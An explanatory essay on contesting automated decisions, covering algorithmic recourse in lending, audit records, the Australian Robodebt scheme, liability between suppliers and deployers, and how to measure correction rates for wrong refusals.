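Kothari and colleagues concluded from the home loan data that a lender could choose XGBoost over a random forest without losing accuracy, and leave fewer people with no way to get approved. On the later figures, XGBoost was by far the worst choice. No type of model reliably leaves more people with a way to change the decision, so an organisation has to test the exact model it will use, and test it again after retraining.

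The check also showed that other programs gave bad advice. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, recommended impossible changes to 42.1 per cent of the people whom the 2023 XGBoost model refused a home loan, and found no way to get approved for another 21.1 per cent who had one. The earlier program by Ustun and colleagues gave impossible advice to 41.1 per cent of the people whom the logistic regression model refused, because it could not handle constraints that link several features. When Kothari and colleagues enforced only simple constraints, such as whole numbers and features that can only increase, almost everybody seemed to have recourse.

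An organisation that finds people like the pensioner can change the model. Our lender's formula gives points for years in a job, so even a pensioner with a perfect record would need 3,000 euros a month. Suppose the lender counted years of steady income instead, and our pensioner had drawn his pension for ten years. He would score 53 now and 61 once the missed payment dropped off his record. The lender would have to check that the new feature predicts repayment as well as the old one. It also has its own reason to try the change. It only learns whether people repay if it approves them, so, as Kothari and colleagues point out, people whom a model always refuses can never show that it was wrong about them.

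Some refusals should be hard to reverse. A platform that filters harmful posts doesn't want people to get past the filter by changing a few words, and it can use the same check to find out whether they could.

### Reasons that lead nowhere

US lenders commonly use feature attribution methods such as SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons they give in refusal letters. But a feature can strongly influence a score without giving the applicant a way to change the result. Cheon and colleagues generated letters with four reasons each for the people whom a logistic regression model refused a home loan. In 77.3 per cent of the SHAP letters and 92.7 per cent of the LIME letters, no change to any one of the four features alone would have led to approval. Removing features that nobody can change helped only a little, and 70.3 per cent of the SHAP letters still contained no useful reason.

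Cheon and colleagues instead propose a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to one feature that would get the person approved. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for loans is two out of three. Any change to the guarantor feature would get her approved, so its score is 1, while her age scores 0.

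The score depends heavily on which changes count as possible. If our applicant could get a raise of up to 1,000 euros in steps of 100, three of the ten possible raises would be enough to change the decision, and her income would score 0.3. If the limit were 2,000 euros, it would score 0.65, although her prospects would be the same. The score is therefore better at showing that a feature can't change the decision on its own than at ranking the features that can. It also treats each feature separately, but 36.8 per cent of the people refused a home loan by logistic regression needed to change two or more features together.

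A list of features to change can still mislead people if it doesn't say in which direction and how far to change them. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant who was using 99 per cent of her available credit. The XGBoost model would have approved her at 66 per cent but not at 55. Another applicant earned 4,100 dollars a month and, by changing income alone, could get approval only by earning at least 581 dollars less. A human adviser would be unlikely to guess either result, and both are good reasons to doubt the model.

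For people with no recourse, Cheon and colleagues sensibly suggest notifying developers or regulators. They also suggest withholding the explanation, which is unwise. The pensioner may have a false entry on his record too, and he needs the lender's reasons to find it. Withholding them would also conflict with US rules, since the official commentary on credit notices bars lenders from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. A lender can instead give two separate lists, one of the reasons for this decision and one of steps that would change the next.

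### When the cut-off moves

Our applicant stays in her job after all and gets her raise to 3,800 euros. A year later she scores 30 + 38 − 16 + 10 = 62. This would have been enough when she got the advice, but the lender has since raised its cut-off to 64, so it refuses her again.

Researchers have developed "robust" methods to deal with this, which search for steps that would still work if the model or the data changed within some plausible range. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed one in 2021, and many variants have followed. If our lender thinks that its cut-off could be anywhere from 60 to 64 in a year's time, it should tell the applicant to aim for 4,000 euros a month, which would give her 64. If the cut-off stays at 60, she would have needed only 3,600, and will have had to find an extra 400 euros a month to guard against a change that the lender controls.

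The cut-off can also rise because people follow the advice. Suppose our lender has money for 100 loans and exactly 100 applicants score 60 or more. The lender tells 50 refused people how to reach 60, and they all do it. Now 150 people qualify for 100 loans. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) simulated this on four real datasets and two artificial ones. When everyone who could reach the old cut-off was told to do so, they put in the effort but were hardly more likely to succeed than if they had done nothing.

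Jabbari then tested higher targets. A single higher target for everybody worked well when the aim was a low or moderate success rate. Targets tailored to each person achieved the highest success rates but required more effort. In one test on income data, allowing more effort raised the success rate of tailored targets from 9.6 to 51.4 per cent, while the average effort required rose from 0.05 to 1.11. A common target achieved about the same success rate with an effort of 0.61.

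When the number of places is fixed, as with a university course or a single vacancy, individual recourse mostly changes who gets them, and no method can add more. If an organisation can accept only 40 of 100 applicants, at most 40 of the 60 it refused can get in next time, and only if all of the original 40 lose out. Lending is usually less limited in this way, since a bank with more reliable customers can often lend more.

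### A promise to honour the advice

Robust methods make the applicant pay for uncertainty about the cut-off. The lender could carry that risk instead by promising to keep to its advice. It might write to her:

"If you stay in your present job and miss no further payments, we will lend to you next September on a monthly income of 3,600 euros. If you change jobs now, you will need 4,400. We will keep to these figures until the end of that month, even if our rules change."

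This is better than a bare counterfactual because it gives the date, covers the most likely side effect and specifies what has to stay the same. Ustun and colleagues warn that people can follow a list of steps and still fail because they unknowingly changed a feature the list didn't mention. The condition about further payments covers the most obvious such feature here.

Keeping the promise costs the lender money. Suppose it raised its cut-off because it wants at least 90 per cent of borrowers to repay, and people with a score of 60 now repay only 87 per cent of the time. If 100 people with that score take up the promise, the lender can expect 13 defaults instead of the 10 it was willing to accept. It could limit the cost by setting an expiry date and making fewer promises when it expects conditions to worsen. It would also need an exception for people who lied about their income. The promise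 is harder to justify when the number of places is fixed, because keeping it would mean turning away another applicant. In that case the organisation should give the person an estimate of their chances and say that it is only an estimate.

A lender should not expect an applicant to spend a year following its advice if it won't honor that advice for the year. Some lenders will say they can't predict their own rules that far ahead. That may be true, but the applicant knows far less about the lender's plans.

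### Improvement and gaming

A friend offers to put our applicant on his firm's payroll for 800 euros a month, which she will secretly pay back. This would raise her recorded income to 3,800 euros without making her any more able to repay a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues describe good recourse as changing both the decision and the fact it is about, which here is whether she will repay. By that description, a real raise would count if the lender then approved the loan and she repaid it, but the friend's arrangement would not.

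Gaming the score hurts other applicants. Suppose 100 people score 60 and 90 of them repay. Another 50 reach 60 by faking their income, and only 35 of them repay. Now 125 of the 150 repay, or 83 per cent, so the lender raises its cut-off and refuses the next honest applicant who scores 60.

Sometimes the advice itself is bad. One option that Ustun and colleagues' program produced for a 28-year-old involved making one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. This would have raised her score under that model, but lenders don't want customers to pay late, and doing so doesn't make anyone a better risk.

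Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup proposed in 2023 to recommend only steps that improve the person's underlying state, using causal knowledge to identify them. In 2025 König and other colleagues studied when advice still works after people have acted on it. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, summarise both papers and add the lender's response. In their setup, the lender gives advice, people follow it, the lender retrains its model on the changed data, and the cycle repeats. They look for a model that retraining would leave unchanged.

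They tested this on a partly artificial loan dataset and on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. As people responded more strongly to the advice, an ordinary model's predictions got worse relative to the stable model's. On the loan data, full retraining never produced a stable model when people responded strongly, but adjusting the model in small steps made steady progress. People's savings also changed a great deal in the simulation, even when nobody could act on savings directly, because changes to other features affected them.

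Avasarala and colleagues assumed that they knew the causal diagram, and for the Taiwanese data they used scores from a statistical model in place of people's real outcomes. Their experiments therefore support the claim that ignoring people's responses makes a model worse, but can't show whether real borrowers who followed such advice would repay more often.

A lender can avoid the worst advice without a full causal model. For each feature, it can ask whether changing it would make a borrower more likely to repay, and leave out the steps that wouldn't. If one of those steps is still the easiest route to approval, the model probably shouldn't use that feature. Removing the feature is more honest than hiding the step, because some applicants will find out about it anyway.

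### The same advice at different prices

Two people can get identical letters saying they need 800 euros more a month, even though one earns 20 euros an hour and would have to work 40 extra hours, while the other earns 12.50 and would have to work 64. The percentile measures that Ustun and colleagues use don't capture this difference, because they measure how unusual a change is in the population, not how hard it is for the person who has to make it.

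An organisation can create further inequality by optimising its advice for refused people as a whole. In one version of Jabbari's method, a program also decides who should receive a recommendation. On one set of income data, it gave advice to 83.9 per cent of the eligible men and 66.7 per cent of the eligible women. The men's success rate rose by 23.1 percentage points and the women's by 11.4. The program weighed total cost against total success, with no requirement to treat the groups equally. The women's average cost was also lower, but that average included the women who received no advice, whose cost was zero.

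Comparing the average effort each group needs to change a decision is a poor test of fairness on its own. An organisation should also compare how many people in each group have any way to get approved, how many receive advice and how many succeed after following it. If it finds a gap, it can choose a model that gives the worse-off group more ways to get approved, rather than one that closes the gap by making recourse harder for everyone else, which would help nobody.

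*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) separates hard limits on what an individual can do from soft ones. In the loan case, an applicant who looks after a parent every evening has a hard limit on her working hours, while a preference not to commute is a soft limit. Organisations can ask people about both. Kothari and colleagues suggest letting people state their own constraints before a program searches for steps. This helps only if the answers are optional and the lender doesn't use them in the lending decision. Otherwise an applicant might reasonably fear that mentioning her parent would count against her.

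### Who chooses the steps

Advising only some people can be efficient and can spare the others wasted effort. On one of Jabbari's artificial datasets, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of a selected group, raised the average effort from 0.148 to 0.223 but the success rate only from 13.9 to 14.4 per cent. Most of the additional effort went into attempts that failed.

But the program makes that choice without their input, and someone who knows a promotion is coming may still want to try. As with very burdensome steps, the lender can list the option with a warning.

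Advice can also steer the people who do receive it. Our lender's formula rewards staying in one job, so its honest advice to the applicant is to turn down the new job at 3,800 euros, which could be a serious mistake for her career. Ji's objection about goals set by someone else applies here, because the lender's rule would shape a decision about her working life. The lender should make clear that it is describing its own rule, not recommending what she should do.

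Steps are more helpful when they differ in kind. Huang and Grote, drawing on the capability approach, say that the options must be diverse enough to suit people with different time frames and different ideas of what counts as a burden. For example, a lender could suggest getting a raise, waiting, or asking for a smaller loan, if its rules allow for all three. Three ways to increase income would amount to one option for someone who can't work more.

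Because its formula is simple, our lender could also tell her how many points she needs and how many each change is worth. She could then work out a plan that no program would have generated, such as taking the better job now and applying for the loan in three years, when a salary of 4,000 euros would be enough.

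## How to repair the system and assign responsibility for its errors

In the original version of the loan case, one of the two missed payments belongs to the applicant's namesake. Suppose the lender accepts this, changes her score to 60 and approves the loan. This solves her problem, but the software that put a stranger's payment on her record is still in use.

If a fault adds somebody else's missed payment to 400 applicants' records and one in twenty of them complains, a lender that decides every complaint correctly will fix 20 records and leave 380 wrong. Most of those 380 people don't know they have anything to complain about, so a better form or a more careful reviewer won't help them. The lender could find them itself if it has kept the right records.

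### Records that someone can check

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, say those records should let an outsider examine both a single decision and the process that produced it. They take this idea from English administrative law, in which judges look at how a public body made a decision, from the first steps through to its effects. They want companies to keep records that cover the whole process, but not to have to meet the legal standards for public bodies.

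They want this breadth because many faults lie outside the model, for example in the purpose an organisation uses it for or in the assumptions of the people who designed it. The scoring formula worked exactly as intended on our applicant, so no study of the formula would have found the error. For our lender, the records might look like this:

| Stage | What the lender records | What a reviewer might find |
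|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why it bought the system and what it asked suppliers | Nobody asked how the credit agency matches payments to people |
| Building the model | Training data, tests, who chose the weights and cut-off | Developers tested the formula only on records they assumed were correct |
| Deciding | Each feature value and its source, the version of the formula, the score, any human change | The agency matched the second payment by name alone |
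| Afterwards | Complaints, findings, corrections and who received them | Nineteen other people had reported the same fault |

The lender can test the log by asking an employee who had nothing to do with the case to run the decision again from it and see whether the result is 52. For this to work, the log has to contain the values as they stood on the day of the decision. If the lender kept only a link to the agency's current record, and the agency had since corrected it, the employee would get 60 and could not tell why the lender had refused the loan.

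Many organisations would probably fail this test. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. The supplier may also have replaced the model by the time somebody complains. An employee could recalculate a lost score by hand from our lender's formula, but might never reconstruct a language model's decision without the prompt. An organisation that buys an AI service should therefore secure access to these records in the contract.

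Cobbe and colleagues warn that logging everything indiscriminately threatens people's privacy, and that an organisation can hide a problem by handing over too much information as well as too little. But incomplete records can lead people to blame the wrong cause. If our lender logged only what its loan officers did, every failure would look like a loan officer's mistake.

### From one complaint to everyone affected

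Lyons and colleagues found that the companies, academics and other groups that responded to Australia's consultation on AI ethics mostly saw contestability as a way to protect individuals. An organisation that takes this view will treat a complaint about a refused loan as resolved once it approves the loan. Tad Hirsch and colleagues, whose work Lyons and colleagues review, also want designers to monitor a system continuously for faults that affect many people. A successful complaint is a good place to start looking for such faults.

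The lender can trace our applicant's case back from the refusal. The arithmetic was right, but the false payment came from the credit agency, which had linked it to her by name and ignored the address. The lender's software then accepted the link, although the lender had her address and could have compared the two addresses. Correcting either fault would have prevented the refusal.

The cause determines how many other people the lender has to look for. A typing mistake may affect one person, a bad matching rule affects people with common names, and a bad scoring rule can affect every applicant. The lender could find the people affected by the matching rule by searching its log for missed payments with a different address from the applicant's. The search would also catch people who had moved house, so the lender would need to check each result. Suppose the search returns 1,000 payments and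 400 belong to somebody else. The lender removes those 400, reruns each affected decision with the formula it used at the time, and finds that 90 refusals become approvals.

The lender should write to those 90 people first and offer them a new decision. The other 310 also need their records corrected, because eight missing points could keep them from getting their next loan. Where the lender can't tell whose payment it is, it has to ask the people concerned. It must not do what Michigan's MiDAS system did and treat silence as confirmation.

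A correction can also make someone worse off. The missed payment moves to the namesake's record and takes eight points off his score. If the lender has given him a loan that he would not have got with the correct score, it should correct the record but let him keep the loan. He didn't cause the mistake, and he has made plans that depend on the money.

The lender also has to tell the credit agency. If the lender corrects only its own copy, the agency's next update may put the false payment back, and other lenders will keep using it. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation to pass a correction on to everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This duty matters most for the agency, which sells the record to many lenders.

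Some people will already have lost money. An applicant who borrowed 10,000 euros elsewhere for a year at 14 per cent interest instead of 8 has paid about 600 euros more, which she can prove with her loan contract. Stress or a missed job is much harder to value. Paying everybody the same amount is quick but gives too little to the people who suffered most, while assessing each case can take years. The lender could let people choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Until the agency changes its matching rule, the lender should also stop deducting points for payments with the wrong address.

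### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm an organisation can do when it reverses individual decisions without fixing the system that made them. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* (Mortgage Business, 2023).

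The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spread yearly income evenly across the year and made people with seasonal or irregular work appear to owe money. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains on the website Austaxpolicy that the method worked particularly badly for students because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide.

In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, when she earns nothing. Her benefit for each fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 150 in that fortnight.

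| | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit per fortnight | $0 | $425 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

She reported her income truthfully and owes nothing, but the robodebt scheme would calculate a debt of 5,525 dollars. Whiteford warned about income averaging in 2017. He told the ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

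Before Robodebt, the department also compared welfare claims with tax records, but its compliance officers examined the file, contacted the person and could require information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the department could act on the tax figure even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it, according to a passage from the official inquiry that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. The department gave people a gross income figure and left them to supply the details. If they didn't respond, it could send debt collectors and take their tax refunds.

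This reversed the burden of proof. Someone might need payslips from a job she had left years earlier, even though the department had a legal power to ask the employer and did not use it. Much of the saving in staff time must have come from skipping the step that would have caught the errors. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, describes evidence the inquiry heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

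### Why successful appeals did not stop it

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the department's use of averaging. The department did not appeal against his decisions or others like them. The Canberra Times reported in *Like reading your own obituary* that the inquiry found the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued as before.

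An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made these cases public. By not appealing, the government gave up a few individual debts and avoided a public ruling that could have threatened the whole scheme. According to a University of Sydney (2023) interview with Carney, it also did not tell all the tribunal's members about the earlier rulings, so the next claimant might have to win the same argument from the beginning. Carney estimated that the tribunal dealt with 0.05 per cent of the false debts, which would be about 200 if there were 400,000.

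Other checks on the scheme also failed. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA, says the government persisted with the scheme for another three years after it had faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), from the legal blog barnoldlaw, notes that the inquiry also criticised the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Ombudsman, which were supposed to oversee government agencies. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid with the government's consent.

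The inquiry was a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public investigation, which the government set up in August 2022. In its final report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several would make automated decisions easier to challenge, or successful challenges harder to ignore:

- The agency should identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials.
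- The tribunal's successor should publish first-level welfare decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or affect policy.
- Unless the law expressly says otherwise, the agency should not collect a debt while somebody is disputing it.
- Government should make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

A private lender could adopt the first of these at little cost. Whenever a reviewer reversed a decision for a reason that could apply to other people, the reviewer would send the case to someone with the authority to change the rule behind it, who would record what they did in response. If reviewers kept reversing decisions for the same reason and the rule did not change, the record would show who had decided to keep it.

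### What the government paid back

The first class action began in November 2019. A year later the government agreed to repay 751 million dollars that it had collected unlawfully, plus 112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. After the royal commission published its findings, the claimants' lawyers challenged this settlement. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that they did so because later evidence had convinced the people leading the case that the settlement was not fair and reasonable.

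The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, it provides 475 million dollars in compensation, 13.5 million for legal costs and up to 60 million for administration. RNZ (2025) put the total cost of repayment and compensation at 2.4 billion dollars. That total seems to include debts the government cancelled before collecting, because the unlawful debts, the interest and the second settlement add up to about 2.39 billion.

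The second settlement only helps people who registered by March 2026, or by 15 May for late registrations. Services Australia says nobody who missed those dates will be considered. Those who registered can choose a fixed payment, which the lawyers expect to make between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments starting in mid-2028. Someone the government wrongly charged in 2016 could therefore wait twelve years for an individually assessed payment.

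Registration can let people update their bank details and report harm that does not appear in any file. But the government had enough information to send these people debt notices, so it could have used the same records to offer them a fixed payment and asked only those who wanted more to apply. People who have moved, are ill or no longer open official letters are the most likely to miss a registration deadline.

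SBS reported that the royal commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and recommended higher welfare payments instead. These would reach people without a claims process but would miss victims who no longer receive benefits.

### Dividing responsibility with the developer

The Australian government both designed and used Robodebt, but many organisations buy their systems, and then the buyer and the supplier can blame each other. On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, concluded that technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their products. It pointed out that these organisations often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm.

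UK law contributes to this because it applies mainly when an organisation starts using a system, according to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Regulators have no power to test a system before its release or to stop the release. In the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), the barrister Louise Hooper said that businesses that contract with each other have to work out for themselves what is reasonable.

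Suppose our lender's software supplier caused the matching fault, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee of 50,000 euros. If 400 people have each lost 600 euros, the lender owes 240,000 euros and can recover less than a quarter of it from the supplier. The supplier therefore has less reason to test its software than if it had to pay for all the damage. A small lender may have had no realistic chance of negotiating a better contract.

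The committee wants Parliament to require due diligence from everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system, with duties that depend on their role and on how serious the risk is. It doesn't say how this would work for a lender, but the loan case suggests a division:

| Who | Answers for |
|---|---|
| Credit agency | Matching payments to the right people, and passing on corrections |
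| Software developer | Testing, stating known limits, supplying logs, warning every customer about a fault that one of them finds |
| Lender | Choosing the system and the cut-off, notifying people, repairing their cases |
| Loan officer | What she could see and had the time and authority to change |

The developer's duty to warn other customers is especially valuable because a lender that discovers the matching fault can repair its own 400 cases but doesn't know who else bought the software. The limit on the loan officer's responsibility prevents the organisation from making her a scapegoat, which is a general danger of human review.

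Our applicant should not have to work out which of the four made the mistake. The lender refused her, so the lender should put her case right and then recover the cost from whoever was at fault. This is fair to the lender only if the contract or the law lets it recover the money. The committee's complaint therefore matters to the applicant too, because a lender that has to bear the whole cost has a reason not to look for other victims.

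Lawyers disagree about whether new liability rules are necessary. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in a July 2026 statement that English law can generally deal with harm caused by AI without a special regime, the law firm Freshfields reports. Software cannot be liable, so the courts have to allocate responsibility among people and companies. According to *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, they will probably do this mainly through contracts, and through negligence law where no contract settles the matter.

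The taskforce may well be right that judges could resolve such a dispute, but its conclusion doesn't answer the committee's objection, because powerful suppliers use contracts to pass on liability. The conclusion also depends on somebody suing. Few people will go to court over 600 euros, and someone who doesn't know that software was involved won't sue its developer.

Robodebt also shows the limits of the committee's approach. The department that raised the debts had developed the scheme itself, so moving responsibility from users to developers would have changed nothing. Someone outside the department needed the power to stop the scheme.

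### The UK government's response

The UK government had two months to respond to the committee. It missed the 14 November deadline, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Campaigners and academics addressed the letter to the prime minister on 17 November and published it on 1 December. They asked for a law with binding duties at every stage of an AI system's life and an independent regulator.

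The closest thing to a reply is a letter that Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, sent to a different committee nine days after the report came out. He wrote that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond to the technology, and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not mention who should be liable for errors.

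The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added to the pressure in November, when *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework. The report is mainly about the most advanced general-purpose models, though, which are very different from a lender's scoring formula. The government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models but has still not introduced a dedicated AI bill, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

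### Challenging a system together

Some faults are invisible in any single case. Janis Wong of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the human rights committee that automated decisions might each look broadly free of bias and still form an unfair pattern. A woman refused a loan cannot tell from her own file whether the lender refuses women more often than men with the same record, but a group that collects several hundred files can.

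Collective challenges also change the costs. Suppose it takes 5,000 euros of a lawyer's time to show that a matching rule is faulty. Nobody would spend that to recover 600 euros, but 400 people sharing the bill would pay 12.50 euros each. The organisation can settle individual claims quietly and keep the rule, as the Australian department did with its tribunal cases, but keeping the rule becomes much more expensive if it has to settle with everybody.

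The Robodebt class actions brought people far more money than the tribunal cases did, but they were a poor way to stop the scheme because the first one began only in the month the government abandoned averaging. A settlement can also end a case too early, as the later dispute over the first settlement suggests. Groups therefore need a way to challenge a rule while it is in use, without first finding hundreds of people it has harmed.

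Publishing the rule makes this possible, because the averaging method alone was enough to show why the debts were wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended consulting the main advocacy groups before changing the welfare system, and considering the public value of legal aid and community legal centres when deciding their funding. Because these organisations see many cases, they can recognise a pattern before individual clients do.

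### Refusing a system outright

A group may conclude that no repair is enough. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a general case for this conclusion about software that uses machine learning to predict individuals' futures and makes decisions about them based on the predictions. An example is COMPAS, which US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other sources to find such systems, and examined eight of the systems closely.

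They found seven recurring kinds of flaw. One is that a good prediction doesn't tell an organisation what to do. A court that knows who is likely to miss a hearing must still decide whether to detain those people or send them a reminder. Another is that developers often can't measure what the organisation cares about, so they predict a substitute, such as arrests in place of crimes. People also have little chance to contest a prediction. Even if our applicant proves that she made a payment last March, she can't prove that she will make one next March.

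Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate by default, unless the developer can show that a particular one avoids these flaws. This reverses the usual burden of proof and would have helped the people in this section, because the organisation would have had to make its case before anyone was harmed. In the final version, published in 2024, they changed their central claim and argued that the problems cause this kind of system "to fail on its own terms", which challenges developers' promises of accuracy, efficiency and fairness. Their article about the research, *AI cannot predict the future*, offers 27 questions for campaigners to ask organisations and developers to ask themselves.

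The argument does not cover Robodebt, which used no machine learning and made a claim about people's past income. The case against Robodebt was simpler, because averaging people's income gave wrong answers and the law did not allow it. The argument also does not settle what to do about our lender. Every lender has to judge whether people will repay, so if ours gave up its formula, its loan officers would have to make the predictions instead.

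The main objection to withdrawing an automated system is that the officers who replace it may make more mistakes, and their mistakes may be harder to find. In Angelova and colleagues' study of bail decisions, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Suppose a lender's formula wrongly decides 50 cases in 1,000 and its officers would get 80 wrong. Withdrawing the formula would produce 30 more errors. If 20 of the formula's 50 errors came from a single fault, repairing it would reduce the total to 30. The officers' 80 errors might each have a different cause and need a separate repair.

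But these totals don't show whether the same person is refused repeatedly. If one officer refuses her unfairly, another may approve her, but a formula will refuse her every time, and so will every other lender that uses it. An organisation also needs evidence before it objects that people would do worse. It can compare the formula's decisions with its records of past staff decisions, and with those officers make on a sample of cases without seeing the score.

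Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include the four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that developers design many of these systems to solve a prediction problem, although using one is an intervention that changes how an organisation treats people. On that view, the lender should compare how often each arrangement predicts repayment correctly and what happens to applicants under it, including how many get a wrong refusal reversed and how long that takes.

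If a system breaks the law, there is no need to compare its errors with those people make. The Australian government could not have defended averaging by showing that its officers also made mistakes. Somebody outside the organisation needs the power to stop such a system. According to Rijo, the UK committee recommended a regulator that could take systems off the market, and wanted high-risk systems to require approval before use.

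An organization that stops an automated system can still automate part of the work. Our lender could let the formula approve people and have an officer decide every case the formula would refuse, so that a person would look at the case before anyone lost a loan because of a false record. Australia could have kept comparing tax and welfare records by computer and, when they didn't match, asked the employer what the person had earned each fortnight.

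## How to measure whether people have control

Our lender could send clear notices, take complaints through a simple form, employ trained reviewers and keep a full log, and still not know whether the people it wrongly refuses eventually get their loans. The easiest figure for it to publish is how often its reviewers confirm the original decision, but that figure can look good even when nearly all of the lender's errors go uncorrected.

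### How 97 per cent of errors can stand

In a hypothetical year, the lender refuses 20,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. Of those wrongly refused, 5 per cent appeal, compared with 1 per cent of those rightly refused. The reviewers reverse 60 per cent of the wrong refusals they see and none of the right ones.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
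| Appeals | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Reversed | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Confirmed on appeal | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Never appealed | 1,900 | 17,820 | 19,720 |

The lender can truthfully report that 79 per cent of appeals (220 of 280) confirmed its decision. But it has corrected only 60 of its 2,000 errors, leaving 97 per cent uncorrected.

A better measure is the correction rate, the share of wrong decisions that the organisation puts right. If appeals are the only way to get a decision corrected, then

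correction rate = share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Here it is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3 per cent. The lender can also use the formula to decide what to improve. If twice as many wrongly refused people appealed, the reviewers would correct 120 errors. If the number of appeals stayed the same but the reviewers' success rate rose from 60 to 90 per cent, they would correct 90. Even perfect reviewers would correct only 100, because they never see the other 1,900 cases. At an organisation where most wrongly refused people already appeal but reviewers rarely correct the errors, better reviewing would correct more errors than encouraging more appeals.

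The lender could also improve its published figure by making its procedure worse. Suppose it hides the complaints form, and only 20 of the wrongly refused people find it, while the 180 others appeal as before. The reviewers now correct 12 errors, and the share of decisions they uphold on appeal rises to 94 per cent.

### Checking refusals that nobody appealed

The lender can't calculate its correction rate from its appeals alone, because it doesn't know it made 2,000 errors. To estimate the number, it has to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, by getting the original records and asking each person whether the facts are right.

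In the example, 1,900 of the 19,720 unappealed refusals are wrong, or 9.6 per cent. A random sample of 400 would typically contain about 39 errors, and the estimated error rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. If each check took an hour, one employee could check the sample in ten weeks.

The check has to catch more errors than an ordinary review. If the checkers also miss four errors in ten, they will find about 23 and report an error rate of 6 per cent. The lender could measure how many errors they miss by including some cases with known errors. It must also report the outcome for people who didn't reply as unknown, because counting them as correctly refused would lower the reported error rate.

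A check of this kind can find false facts and misapplied rules, but not people who would have repaid even though their records predicted they wouldn't. To estimate how many such people there are, the lender would have to approve a random sample of refused applicants and see who repaid, and it would lose money on those who defaulted.

### Medicare Advantage denials

Outsiders can learn little from published figures when nobody checks a sample of the decisions, as in US health insurance. About 33 million people get Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, through private Medicare Advantage plans. The insurers that run these plans often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Some use artificial intelligence to review these requests, but the published figures don't separate automated denials from others.

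Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials. The insurers overturned 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials at least partly, or about 9 per cent of all denials.

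We could conclude that four in five of the other denials were wrong too only if the people who appealed were a random sample of everyone denied. A doctor has limited time and will probably appeal the cases she expects to win, which would make the remaining denials more often right. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know that they can.

Assuming every appeal reached the right answer, the appeals data show only that the insurers were wrong in somewhere between 9 per cent of denials, if all the unappealed denials were right, and 98 per cent, if all of them were wrong.

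Even the 9 per cent figure may overstate the share of mistakes because, as KFF points out, an insurer may overturn a denial after the doctor supplies a document missing from the first request. The patient waits whether the insurer misjudged a complete request or denied an incomplete one. The insurer needs better reviewers to fix the first problem, but it could address the second by asking for the missing document before deciding.

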